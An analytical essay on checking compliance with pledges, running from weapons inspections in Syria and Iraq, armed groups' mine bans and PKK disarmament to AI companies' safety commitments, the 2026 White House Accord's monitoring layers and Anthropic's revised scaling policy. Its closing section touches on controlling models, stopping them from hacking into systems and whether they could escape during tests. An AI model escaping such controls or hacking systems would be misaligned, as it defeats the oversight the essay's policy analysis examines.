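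In September 1993 the IAEA reported no indication that South Africa's inventory was incomplete or that any part of its weapons programme had survived. *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Heinonen, 2014) points out that the agency was still checking the production of low-enriched uranium. Such estimates always have a margin of error. If a plant's records imply that it made 1,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, give or take 5%, a state could hide 50 kilograms within that margin, roughly enough for a crude bomb. The IAEA's conclusion therefore rested partly on South Africa's conduct as well as on the calculations. No evidence of a hidden bomb has emerged since.

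### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, and under threat of American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the convention, confirmed that all the declared chemicals and all 27 declared production facilities had been destroyed.

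Inspectors soon found that the declaration was incomplete. By September 2021, Syria had amended it 17 times, and 20 issues were still unresolved (Al-Bab, *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons*, 2021). The amendments followed discoveries by investigators, which suggests that Syria was admitting what they could already show. An amendment can be a good sign if a state finds a forgotten store and reports it unprompted. In late 2020 the OPCW took samples that contained a warfare agent Syria had never declared making (Global Issues, *Nearly 8 years on, ‘gaps, inconsistencies, discrepancies’ remain over Syria chemical weapons*, 2021).

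Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor let inspectors into places they had been unable to reach. The inspectors had visited more than 20 locations by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), and Syria might have had to declare at least four of them. They had also found a chemical warfare agent in buried barrels, dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and thousands of pages of documents. Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026) notes that some of the munitions were the same types as those used at Ghouta and in two attacks in 2017, which supports earlier findings about who was responsible.

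In June 2026 Syria's new government amended the country's chemical weapons declaration to add a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions. The OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs in August. In early November its inspectors identified what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a Syrian state news agency report.

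These discoveries prove that Assad's declaration was incomplete, but not that he kept a large stock of chemical agents. *Syria announces 1st chemical materials destruction since fall of Assad regime* (News, 2026) reports that a US envoy described the munitions awaiting destruction as Category 3, the convention's class for unfilled munitions and equipment, and mentioned empty aerial bombs. However, 19 of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised since 2014 were still open in May, and the OPCW says they involve large quantities of potentially undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

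The OPCW has information that more than 100 undeclared locations may have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons programme. Inspectors have concentrated on high-priority sites, so the results so far don't show how many of the locations were actually involved. Evidence can also go missing even when a government cooperates. The OPCW visited locations near Aleppo in January 2026, and the Syrian army later opened an investigation into the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from one of them, which Syria had reported.

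For more than a decade, the OPCW said only that it could not consider Syria's chemical weapons declaration accurate and complete. It did not claim to know what Syria was hiding or where, and the evidence has supported that caution.

### Iraq's concealment and its denial

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its long-range missiles. Iraq declared some chemical weapons and missiles but denied ever having had a biological weapons programme. That summer it secretly destroyed many of its undeclared weapons with no inspectors present, and it kept few records.

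UN inspectors exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme largely by tracing its purchases. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient used to grow bacteria, in 1988. Iraq said this was for hospitals, but hospitals use far less, and the inspectors could not account for about 17 tonnes. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological agents but denied putting them in weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents.

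Kamel also told the UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons. This turned out to be close to the truth, but few people outside the UN heard about his claim until 2003.

The inspectors left in December 1998 and returned in November 2002. The next month Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages, saying it no longer had any banned weapons. The American and British governments did not believe it and invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and found no credible sign that it had resumed production. American troops found thousands of old chemical munitions over the following years, but these dated from before 1991.

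A US commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that American intelligence had been "dead wrong" in almost all its pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It traced part of the error to 1991, when inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further advanced than the agencies had thought. Analysts were determined not to underestimate Iraq again, and the commission found that they had in effect come to demand proof that Iraq had no weapons. Britain's Butler Review (2004) described a similar overcorrection, in which worst-case estimates became the accepted view.

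Iraq's record justified starting with a high probability that it was lying. The mistake was to use the record again when interpreting new evidence, so that an empty site counted as a sign of skilful hiding. Suppose an observer was 90% sure that Iraq had weapons, and inspections had a 70% chance of finding them if they existed. If the inspectors find nothing, the observer's confidence should fall to 73%, which is still high but below the near-certainty that the American and British governments expressed. By March 2003 the UN had carried out more than 700 inspections without finding a stockpile. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, later said that they had found anything at only three of the sites that intelligence agencies suggested, and none of it was a weapon of mass destruction.

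Iraq's secret destruction of weapons in 1991 also made it look guilty. Because Iraq couldn't properly document the destruction, inspectors recorded large quantities of chemical and biological agents as unaccounted for, and officials spoke of these quantities as if they still existed. Blix warned the Security Council in February 2003 not to jump to that conclusion, though he didn't rule it out.

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to think he might still have weapons of mass destruction. Iraq's late efforts to comply also looked suspicious. American intelligence intercepted one officer telling another to remove references to nerve agents from radio instructions. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, played the recording to the Security Council as evidence of concealment. *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), a US military study of captured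 records and interviews, concluded that the officers had probably been clearing out leftovers from the old programme to satisfy the inspectors. An officer might give that order whether Iraq was hiding nerve agents or getting rid of old paperwork, so the recording did little to show which was true (its likelihood ratio was close to 1).

Analysts also noticed more tanker trucks at suspected chemical sites in 2002 and inferred that activity there was increasing. The Silberman–Robb commission found that the United States had simply begun to photograph the sites more often.

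### When several reports share one source

Much of the evidence that Iraq was making biological weapons again came from one Iraqi engineer in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who said he had worked on mobile laboratories. German intelligence passed on about a hundred reports from its interviews with him but did not let American intelligence officers question him before the war. Powell told the Security Council that four sources had described the laboratories. One was Curveball, who later admitted he had lied. Another was a defector whom American defence intelligence had labelled a fabricator nine months earlier, in a notice that the people preparing the speech had missed.

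A simple calculation shows how much an error about sources can matter. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has a hidden stockpile, which is odds of 1 to 4. Two informants then report one. Each report is four times as probable if the stockpile exists as if it doesn't. (The ratio here measures evidence of a violation, where earlier it measured evidence of compliance.)

| What the observer has | Odds of a stockpile | Probability |
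|---|---|---|
| No reports | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One report | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Two independent reports | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two reports, the second repeating the first | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has an undeclared stockpile, and then an informant reports one. If the report is four times as likely when the stockpile exists as when it doesn't (a likelihood ratio of 4), the chance rises to 50%. If a second informant only repeats what he heard from the first, he would do so whether or not the stockpile exists, so his report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the estimate at 50%. An observer who mistook five copies of the first report for five independent reports would be 99.6% sure that the stockpile exists.

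The observer often doesn't know whether the second report is a copy of the first. Suppose there is an even chance that it is, and that an independent informant would report a stockpile 80% of the time if it existed and 20% of the time if it didn't. The second report then has a 90% chance of arriving if the stockpile exists and a 60% chance if it doesn't, a ratio of only 1.5. An observer who was 50% sure after the first report should now be 60% sure, compared with 50% if the second report were known to be a copy and 80% if it were known to be independent.

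The Silberman–Robb commission found that the president's daily intelligence briefings gave the impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources. Before treating one report as corroboration of another, an analyst therefore has to trace both to the person or instrument they came from. This is difficult because intelligence agencies hide their sources' identities from one another, so two agencies can use the same defector without knowing it.

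### Using intelligence in public

The public is even less able to trace an intelligence report to its source. Publishing an intercepted call alerts the speakers that someone is listening, and publishing a spy's report may get the spy killed. Governments therefore tend to announce their conclusions and withhold the evidence. Satellite images are easier to release, which helped the IAEA's case against North Korea.

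Governments also choose what to declassify, and a government that wants support for a policy has a reason to publish the intelligence that favours it and leave out the doubts. This can mislead people even if none of the evidence is invented. In August 2002 the US vice-president, Dick Cheney, cited Hussein Kamel's testimony in arguing that Iraq had resumed its nuclear weapons effort, but didn't mention that Kamel had told the UN that Iraq's banned weapons were gone. In 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee found that a published summary of the intelligence on Iraq had left out caveats that were in the classified version, and the Butler Review made a similar criticism of the British government's dossier.

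Accusations of selectivity can also be partisan. In 2008 the same Senate committee reported that officials' statements about Iraq had often gone beyond the intelligence, but most of its Republican members objected that the report was selective about whose statements it examined.

When a government publishes only part of its evidence, observers can assume that the rest is weaker, as they would if a seller published only some of its test results. They should make some allowance for secrecy, since the government may be withholding its best report to avoid exposing a spy.

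An accused state can do little to rebut secret evidence. It can't question an unnamed witness, and its denial proves little because a guilty state would also deny the charge. It can open a building to inspectors, but the accuser can always name another. More specific accusations are fairer because an innocent state can try to disprove a claim about a named site and date.

Guilty states can also exploit the secrecy. North Korea accused the IAEA of joining a hostile country's plot. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reported that Russia, an ally of Assad, questions the OPCW's findings about his government and demands "clear, verifiable evidence". That standard is reasonable, even though Russia has an obvious motive to demand it. Bombs that inspectors have found and examined come much closer to meeting it than an anonymous report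 does.

Governments can give their evidence to inspectors, who can test it without publishing it. In January 2003 President George W. Bush said that, according to the British government, Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. In February the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show a sale by Niger, and within weeks the IAEA told the Security Council that the documents were forgeries. Britain said its claim rested on other intelligence, and the Butler Review later judged the claim well founded. But Britain had not shared that intelligence with the IAEA, so the inspectors could not test it before the war.

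## Pledges by armed groups and how they are checked

Outsiders checking whether an armed group is keeping a promise have fewer rights than the inspectors who went to Syria or North Korea. No treaty body can demand entry to a guerrilla camp, and the government of the country where the camp is located is usually trying to destroy it. Armed groups still make promises about mines and disarmament, and some have let outsiders check whether they kept them.

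### Why groups make pledges and hide breaches

A group that hopes to govern wants civilians and foreign governments to see it as a legitimate authority. A group with fighters in prison may offer to disarm in return for their release. Others want a seat at peace talks, or want aid agencies to work in their territory. Mines also kill a group's own fighters and supporters, so some leaders may be glad to give them up even without these incentives.

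The same motives give a group reason to hide a breach. If it admits laying a mine, it damages the reputation it signed the pledge to gain, gives its enemy propaganda and may expose its commanders to prosecution. Mines are also a cheap way to protect a camp from a stronger army, so some leaders may sign for the reputation and let their units keep their mines. Others sign sincerely but can't enforce the pledge, because their units are scattered or a faction has stopped obeying.

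### What makes checking hard

Geneva Call, a humanitarian organisation based in Switzerland, has asked armed groups to renounce anti-personnel mines since 2000. *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms* (Bongard and Somer, 2011) describes how Geneva Call checks whether the groups keep their promises. Bongard and Somer both worked for Geneva Call, as did the colleague who wrote their account of the Philippines, so their praise of the system is weaker evidence than their descriptions of its failures.

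By early 2012, 41 groups from ten countries and territories had signed Geneva Call's pledge, and its staff had visited 29 of them. Seven of the other 12 dissolved soon after signing. Governments, not the groups, refused access to the remaining five.

Even an inspector who gets in may find little, because mines are small enough to move overnight and many groups can make their own from ordinary explosives. A mine that goes off is harder to hide, but several groups and their splinter factions may be active in the same area, which makes it hard to tell who laid it.

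A government fighting an armed group often knows the most about an explosion but also has a reason to blame the group. In May 2009 a mine killed Turkish soldiers near Çukurca, and the army blamed the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), whose armed wing had signed Geneva Call's pledge three years earlier. Leaked recordings later suggested that the army had laid the mine itself, and a Turkish general went on trial.

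### Geneva Call's Deed of Commitment

The pledge is called the Deed of Commitment. A group's leaders sign it, usually in the room in Geneva's city hall where governments adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864. They promise never to use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines, to destroy any they have, and to cooperate in mine clearance. They also agree in advance to inspections, so Geneva Call doesn't need new permission each time it wants to send a team.

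The group then reports on its own conduct. A standard form, introduced in 2004, covers possible violations, orders and punishments, and the number and types of mines in storage. Of the 41 signatories, 38 had reported, and the other three dissolved shortly after signing. But a group can file a false report, and some signatories gave only fragmentary information or no precise count of their mines. Geneva Call had also asked six signatories to respond to allegations against them, and all six did, four after an internal investigation.

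Geneva Call compares these reports with information from third parties, such as mine clearance organisations, journalists and ceasefire monitors. Bongard and Somer credit these sources with helping to resolve several cases. But some sources won't give details because they fear for their informants or their own access. Local media often take a side, or leave out how a device was set off, which determines whether the pledge prohibits it.

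If an allegation is serious and credible and other sources can't settle it, Geneva Call can send a verification mission to question the group, interview witnesses and examine the site. It sent only three in the first decade or so, two to the Philippines and one to Somalia. Staff made many more routine visits but didn't always inspect weapons stores during these. No signatory ever refused a visit.

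The only penalty is a public announcement by Geneva Call that a group has broken its promise or refused to cooperate, and Geneva Call treats this as a last resort. The penalty matters most to groups that value their reputation, and hardly at all to a group that signed for a brief advantage it has already gained.

### Two missions to the Moro Islamic Liberation Front

The Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a Muslim separatist group in the southern Philippines, was one of the first signatories. It was soon accused of still using mines. In 2002 Geneva Call sent a mission, but the Philippine government, citing security, didn't let the mission's foreign members, including the technical experts, visit the relevant sites.

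The most useful evidence came from the Front itself, which acknowledged using explosives that a fighter sets off by pulling a string. It believed the pledge allowed them because a person decides when the device explodes. The mission disagreed because a passer-by could sometimes trip the string, and the Front agreed to stop using them. The Front would have sincerely but wrongly answered no if an inspector had asked only whether it used banned mines.

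Heavy fighting in August 2008 led to new allegations, mostly from the Philippine army and police. Geneva Call got details from the government and asked the Front about each incident. The Front denied involvement in some and said the weapons it had used in others were legal. Most civilians had fled, so almost nobody else could say what had happened.

A second mission went in November 2009, more than a year after the first of these allegations. This time both sides agreed and sent representatives with the team. The team had to establish whether anyone had used anti-personnel mines, whether the Front was responsible, and whether its commanders knew or should have known. It concluded that someone had used mines in two incidents and probably in a third. It could not prove who was responsible, though it thought forces associated with the Front had likely been involved in one incident.

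The government was therefore right that there had been mines, but its accusation against the Front remained unproven. The delay probably weakened the evidence, and witnesses may have spoken less freely with both warring parties present. The mission still led the Front to agree to teach its fighters about the ban and to consider adding it to its code of conduct.

### Open stores and destroyed mines

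The authorities in Puntland, a self-governing region of Somalia, signed the pledge in 2002. Four years later, United Nations monitors reported that Ethiopia had sent them 180 anti-personnel mines. Both governments denied it, and the monitors didn't reply when Geneva Call asked for their source. In July 2007, Puntland's military commander let a Geneva Call team inspect several of the camps named in the report. The team found no undeclared anti-personnel mines, and the 48 that Puntland had declared in 2004 were still in storage.

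Opening the camps was a good sign, but Puntland had eight months beforehand to move anything it wanted to hide. A British mine clearance organisation helped destroy the 48 declared mines in 2008, and later destroyed another 460 in Puntland. Bongard and Somer present the 460 as evidence of good faith, without explaining where they came from. If those mines were in official stores in 2004, Puntland had declared fewer than a tenth of its mines.

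The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara from Morocco, signed the pledge in 2005 and destroyed its mines in stages in front of outside witnesses. By January 2019 it had destroyed more than 20,000 and announced that none were left. The witnesses could count the mines that were blown up, but not any that the group had kept. The Polisario had also dug many of its mines out of Moroccan minefields, so it could probably have found more.

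Destroying mines was still much stronger evidence than a promise, because a group planning to lay mines would be less willing to do it. It also reduced the harm the group could do if it changed its mind. When the Polisario's ceasefire with Morocco collapsed in November 2020, neither side could use the mines that had been destroyed.

### How good the record is

Bongard and Somer call the signatories' record good. Geneva Call had found conclusive evidence in only one case that a signatory had used, made or acquired banned mines. But it had carried out only three verification missions, and conclusive proof is hard to obtain, so it would probably have missed many violations. Bongard and Somer quote an outside expert in support, the law professor Andrew Clapham, and disclose that he sat on Geneva Call's board from 2004 to 2010.

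Landmine Monitor, an annual survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, is more independent, though Geneva Call grew out of that campaign. For 2010–2011 it confirmed that armed groups had used anti-personnel mines in four countries: Afghanistan, Colombia, Myanmar and Pakistan. Of these, only Myanmar had any groups that had signed the pledge. That fits the claim that signatories mostly keep the pledge, but it doesn't show that signing changed their behaviour, because groups that had little use for mines may have been the most willing to sign.

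### The IRA's weapons

The Irish Republican Army (IRA), which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, disarmed in the presence of an international commission led by a Canadian general, John de Chastelain. The 1998 peace agreement aimed for disarmament within two years. In 2000 and 2001 two foreign statesmen, Martti Ahtisaari and Cyril Ramaphosa, inspected some of the IRA's hidden arms dumps and confirmed that the weapons were secure. The IRA then put weapons beyond use four times between October 2001 and September 2005.

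A Catholic priest, Alec Reid, and a Methodist minister, Harold Good, watched the final round. They could confirm that the commission was honestly describing what it had seen, which mattered because it published no photographs or inventory. Ian Paisley, the leader of the largest unionist party, objected that the IRA had approved the witnesses.

The commission and the clergymen could see only the weapons that the IRA brought. The commission concluded that the IRA had given up its whole arsenal, partly because the quantities matched estimates by the British and Irish security forces. As with South Africa's uranium, the margin of error in such estimates was large enough to hide a small stock.

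In early 2006 a separate body, the Independent Monitoring Commission, said it had received reports that the IRA had kept some weapons. De Chastelain's commission found no reason to change its conclusion, and Irish police told it they had no such intelligence. In 2015 the British government judged that a much-reduced IRA still existed and had access to some weapons.

The IRA may therefore have kept some guns, but it has not resumed its war. Its conduct over two decades is better evidence of whether it meant to end the war than a complete inventory of its weapons would have been in 2005, because a group that hands over every rifle can buy more.

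### The PKK's disarmament since 2025

The PKK has fought the Turkish state since 1984, in a conflict that has killed more than 40,000 people. In February 2025 its jailed founder, Abdullah Öcalan, called on it to disarm, and in May it announced that it would disband. Two months later, about thirty fighters burned their weapons in northern Iraq in front of politicians and officials. ČT24's *Turecký parlament schválil zákon, který by umožnil propuštění části členů PKK* calls the ceremony symbolic and reports that the future of thousands of PKK members is at stake.

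Most later evidence comes from the two sides themselves. KurdPress' *Will Turkey approve the disarmament of the PKK?* reports that the PKK said on 13 November 2026 it had left more than ten caves and military positions in two months. Turkish security sources quoted in Daily Sabah's *PKK abandons more shelters in Iraq as terror-free Türkiye gains pace* (2026) said the group had vacated four shelters by 8 October and another 14 on 18 November.

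Daily Sabah's *Parliament gears up for monitoring terror-free Türkiye* reports that President Erdoğan has said nearly all the caves in three regions of northern Iraq are clear. When two enemies agree that a cave is empty, it probably is, but their agreement is weaker evidence now that the Turkish government also benefits if the process appears to be working.

An empty cave also doesn't show where its weapons went. In *Silah bırakma sürecinde kritik eşik*, the journalist Bülent Aydemir points out that nobody has published an inventory of surrendered weapons that outsiders could check. He adds that the PKK's positions in another region, Gara, were still a major concern.

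Turkey's parliament passed a law on the disarmament on 10 August 2026, by 468 votes to 88. It makes legal relief for PKK members depend on these steps, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye enacts legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026):

1. Turkey's security agencies determine that the PKK has ceased to exist in practice and surrendered all its weapons and ammunition.
2. The National Security Council, chaired by the president, confirms their finding.
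3. The government publishes the confirmation in the official gazette.
4. The authorities can then defer eligible investigations and prosecutions, for five years if the maximum sentence is 15 years or less and for ten years if it is longer.

Xinhua's *Turkish parliament passes landmark legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026) reports that the law allows lower-ranking members who took no part in killings or other serious crimes to return from Iraq, but excludes Öcalan and other senior leaders.

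The bodies that check the PKK are not very independent of one another. A coordination board led by the vice-president has a subcommittee for monitoring and verification. Its members include the head of the intelligence agency and the ministers of justice, foreign affairs, interior and defence, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye forms four panels to oversee PKK disarmament* (2026). These four ministers also sit on the National Security Council, so the council's confirmation is hardly an independent check.

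Parliament has its own monitoring committee, which first met on 4 December. It started with 15 of its 19 seats filled because the main opposition party and one other refused to join, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Monitoring panel holds first meeting on anti-terror bid*. The committee therefore lacks some of the members with most reason to question the government's findings. The speaker of parliament says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Parliament to form panel to monitor PKK disarmament* that no foreign state or international organisation needs to monitor the process, so Turkey has no equivalent of de Chastelain's commission.

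Many people expected the National Security Council to rule on the PKK's disarmament in late November. Its statement mentioned "concrete progress" but confirmed nothing, and still listed the PKK among terrorist organisations. bianet's *MGK "teyit, tespit" yapmadı, bildiri her zamanki gibi* points out that the law sets no deadline for the council. Aydemir had reported before the meeting that confirmation might slip to January. Without that confirmation, the legal relief had not begun by early December, although the PKK had left many positions.

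### Exchanging concessions in stages

A government can limit what it loses to a false pledge by exchanging concessions in stages. If it agrees to trade 1,000 prisoners for 1,000 weapons and frees all the prisoners first, it may get nothing back. If the two sides instead exchange 100 for 100 in ten rounds, with the government going first each time, it can lose at most 100 releases. The group also has a reason to continue, because if it kept its weapons in the third round, for example, it would gain 100 releases but forfeit the remaining 700.

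This incentive weakens as the rounds run out. In the tenth, the group has nothing more to lose, so a dishonest group may deliver nine times and cheat once. A government can prevent this by keeping some leverage after the last round. Northern Ireland freed its paramilitary prisoners on licence and could return them to prison if they went back to violence. Turkey's deferrals could work similarly, because a prosecutor can resume a deferred case but not a pardoned one.

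The side that goes first bears more of the risk. Northern Ireland had released most of its eligible prisoners by July 2000, more than a year before the IRA gave up any weapons. Turkey requires the PKK to surrender everything before it defers any case. That protects the state almost completely, but a sincere PKK would have to give up all its bargaining power before learning whether the state would do its part. Unsurprisingly, the pro-Kurdish DEM Party called in November for the government to move on to legal reform at once.

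Staged exchanges can also stall honest groups, which is the main objection to them. Suppose inspectors check each of ten rounds, with a 30% chance of catching a violation and a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. A group that cheats in every round has only about a 3% chance of passing them all, but an honest group has a 40% chance of being wrongly accused at least once. If any accusation halts the whole process, one false claim by opponents of the deal or one violation by a disobedient unit can be enough to stop it.

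A long halt can make an honest group less likely to disarm, because its fighters may conclude that they gain nothing by giving up weapons. The two sides can reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand that a dispute will suspend only the step it concerns, and that the checkers must rule on it by a fixed date. Turkey's law includes neither rule for the most important decision. It also requires the group to surrender all its weapons. Inspectors can never fully prove that this has happened, so the council must eventually accept some uncertainty or never confirm it.

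### Which groups keep their pledges

Hyeran Jo's *Compliant Rebels* (2015) compares how rebel groups treat civilians, whether they use child soldiers, and whether they let the Red Cross visit their detainees. Jo finds that groups are more likely to follow international law when they seek legitimacy from people at home and abroad who care about human rights. It therefore helps an observer to know whether a group depends on such people, for example because its political party needs votes or because the group wants recognition for a new state.

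*Homelands versus Minelands* (2019), Tanisha Fazal and Margarita Konaev's study of who signs Geneva Call's pledge, emphasises legitimacy, which separatist groups particularly need if they want other states to recognise them. If the groups that sign would have behaved better anyway, a signature can help predict a group's conduct without having improved it. That may be enough for a mediator deciding whether to rely on the group, but a donor deciding whether to fund more signing ceremonies needs to know whether they change conduct.

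The government's behaviour matters too. In *International Conventions and Nonstate Actors* (2018), Kristian Gleditsch and colleagues model the choices of governments and armed groups over mines together, and their evidence suggests that each side's choice depends on the other's. A group that signed a pledge while the government was also giving up mines may therefore reconsider if the government starts laying them again.

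An armed group that wants legitimacy has reason to hide violations as well as to avoid them, so its desire for legitimacy predicts compliance best where violations are hard to hide. A massacre usually leaves witnesses, so a group that wants recognition has good reason to avoid one. The same group might keep a few crates of mines in a cave in case the peace fails, because they are much easier to conceal.

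## What AI developers promised and what they did

Like armed groups that renounce mines, AI developers improve their reputation by promising to be careful, and much of what they promise happens where outsiders can't see it. Companies test their models, guard the weights and make release decisions internally, so observers have had to judge most of these promises from what the companies chose to publish.

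### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies made the first major set of promises in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* called the promises "a critical step toward developing responsible AI". Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

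The companies made eight commitments. They promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to look for dangerous abilities (red-teaming) and to share what they learned about risks. They would protect their model weights and reward outsiders who found flaws. They would develop ways to mark AI-generated content, report what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

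Wang and colleagues point out that the July commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. A company whose best model was weaker than GPT-4 could release it without doing anything it had promised. The September commitments covered any model more powerful than the company's own best existing one. The companies intended to keep both sets of commitments only until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House set up no way to monitor compliance.

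In May 2024, sixteen organisations, including some from South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates, agreed to a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024), each organisation would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks were intolerable and explain how the organisation would keep risks below them. "In the extreme", an organisation that could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds would not develop or deploy it at all.

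Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but checking whether a model has crossed a threshold is much harder because the company sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. The Seoul text states that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold, but doesn't specify who should be able to do so. Companies had to explain only "how, if at all" outsiders were involved. They could also change their approach if they published their reasons.

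### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a one-page voluntary agreement with four layers of control:

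1. The company monitors its models during training and use, and tries to stop them from hacking or otherwise getting into systems they shouldn't.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and makes sure that the company acts on them.

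Under the Accord, the companies are to meet regularly to develop standards. It doesn't create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. On 3 December the companies met administration officials and agreed dates for some of the steps, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do | What an outsider could check |
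|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | Who the auditor is, if the company names one |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls | Whether the announcement appears |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The standards, if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether the company reports a meeting |

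The dates make the Accord easier to check, but all four steps concern setting up the controls, and a company could complete them on time with an auditor who sees very little. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, it can pick a lenient one, as the factories in Gujarat could. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also added outside certification, with no discernible effect on members' average emissions. The last step is weaker still because it only requires a company to aim to hold a committee meeting, so a company could claim to have complied even if the committee never met.

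### What companies had shown by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues tested the 2023 commitments by scoring 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using only material the companies had published by 31 December 2024. The average score was 53% in the version shortened for AIES, an academic conference on AI and ethics, and 52% or 54% in other versions. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60%.

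Part of this spread probably has little to do with good faith. By the cut-off date, Apple had been a signatory for only about five months and OpenAI for seventeen. Wang and colleagues also accept that some commitments did not suit every company. For example, a promise to guard model weights means less at a company that mostly uses other companies' models.

Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The commitment had three indicators, each worth one point: cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could reach the weights. The five companies that scored above zero (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) together earned about eight of their 15 possible points, so even they showed only about half of what the commitment described.

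A zero is only weak evidence of poor security, because only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, included a promise to publish anything. Suppose half of the companies with good security publish enough to earn the point, as do a tenth of those with poor security. An observer who was 60% confident that a company's security was good should lower that to about 45% after seeing a zero.

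High scores need as much caution as low ones. Wang and colleagues left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis because they wanted companies to control their own scores. That makes the comparison fairer, but it also means no outside evidence could lower a company's score. A company that published a detailed but false account of its red-teaming would have earned the point. The study therefore shows which companies gave assurances specific enough to check, but someone else would still have to check them.

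A score also doesn't show that the pledge changed anything, since a company that was already red-teaming its models in 2022 would earn the same point as one that started because it had signed. OpenAI's 83.3% is weak evidence of how it later behaved in areas the commitments did not cover. None of the 30 indicators measured whether a company could keep its models from escaping during a test.

In February 2024, a group of technology companies signed an accord in Munich promising to fight deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, later reviewed what the signatories had done and took their claims as given. Such a review can produce a useful list of what companies say they did, but the list would include any false claims along with the true ones.

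Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, explaining what they did about each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. Observers could then tell a company that had done nothing from one that had acted but not reported it. The researchers also want these disclosures to be verifiable, which a report alone would not ensure.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

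Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic would now pause for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

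The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also introduced regular reports on its models' risks and published a plan of safety goals.

The argument may well be correct, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors. A pause would hurt a developer most when rivals are close behind, so the old promise was most valuable to observers in the situation that the new version exempts. For almost two and a half years, observers could rely on a promise that the company would withdraw when it became hard to keep.

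Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, which is what the Seoul text requires of a company that changes its approach. This counts in its favour, because a company that wanted to deceive people could have left the old words in place and ignored them. But the new promise is harder to check. To judge whether Anthropic should have paused, an outsider now has to know how far ahead it is, as well as how dangerous its model is and how good its safeguards are. Most of the evidence on all three is inside AI companies.

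### How a framework became enforceable

California's SB 53 has made it riskier for developers to ignore their own frameworks. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish a framework and follow it. The law lists topics the framework must cover, but each company still chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. The law also bars these companies from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

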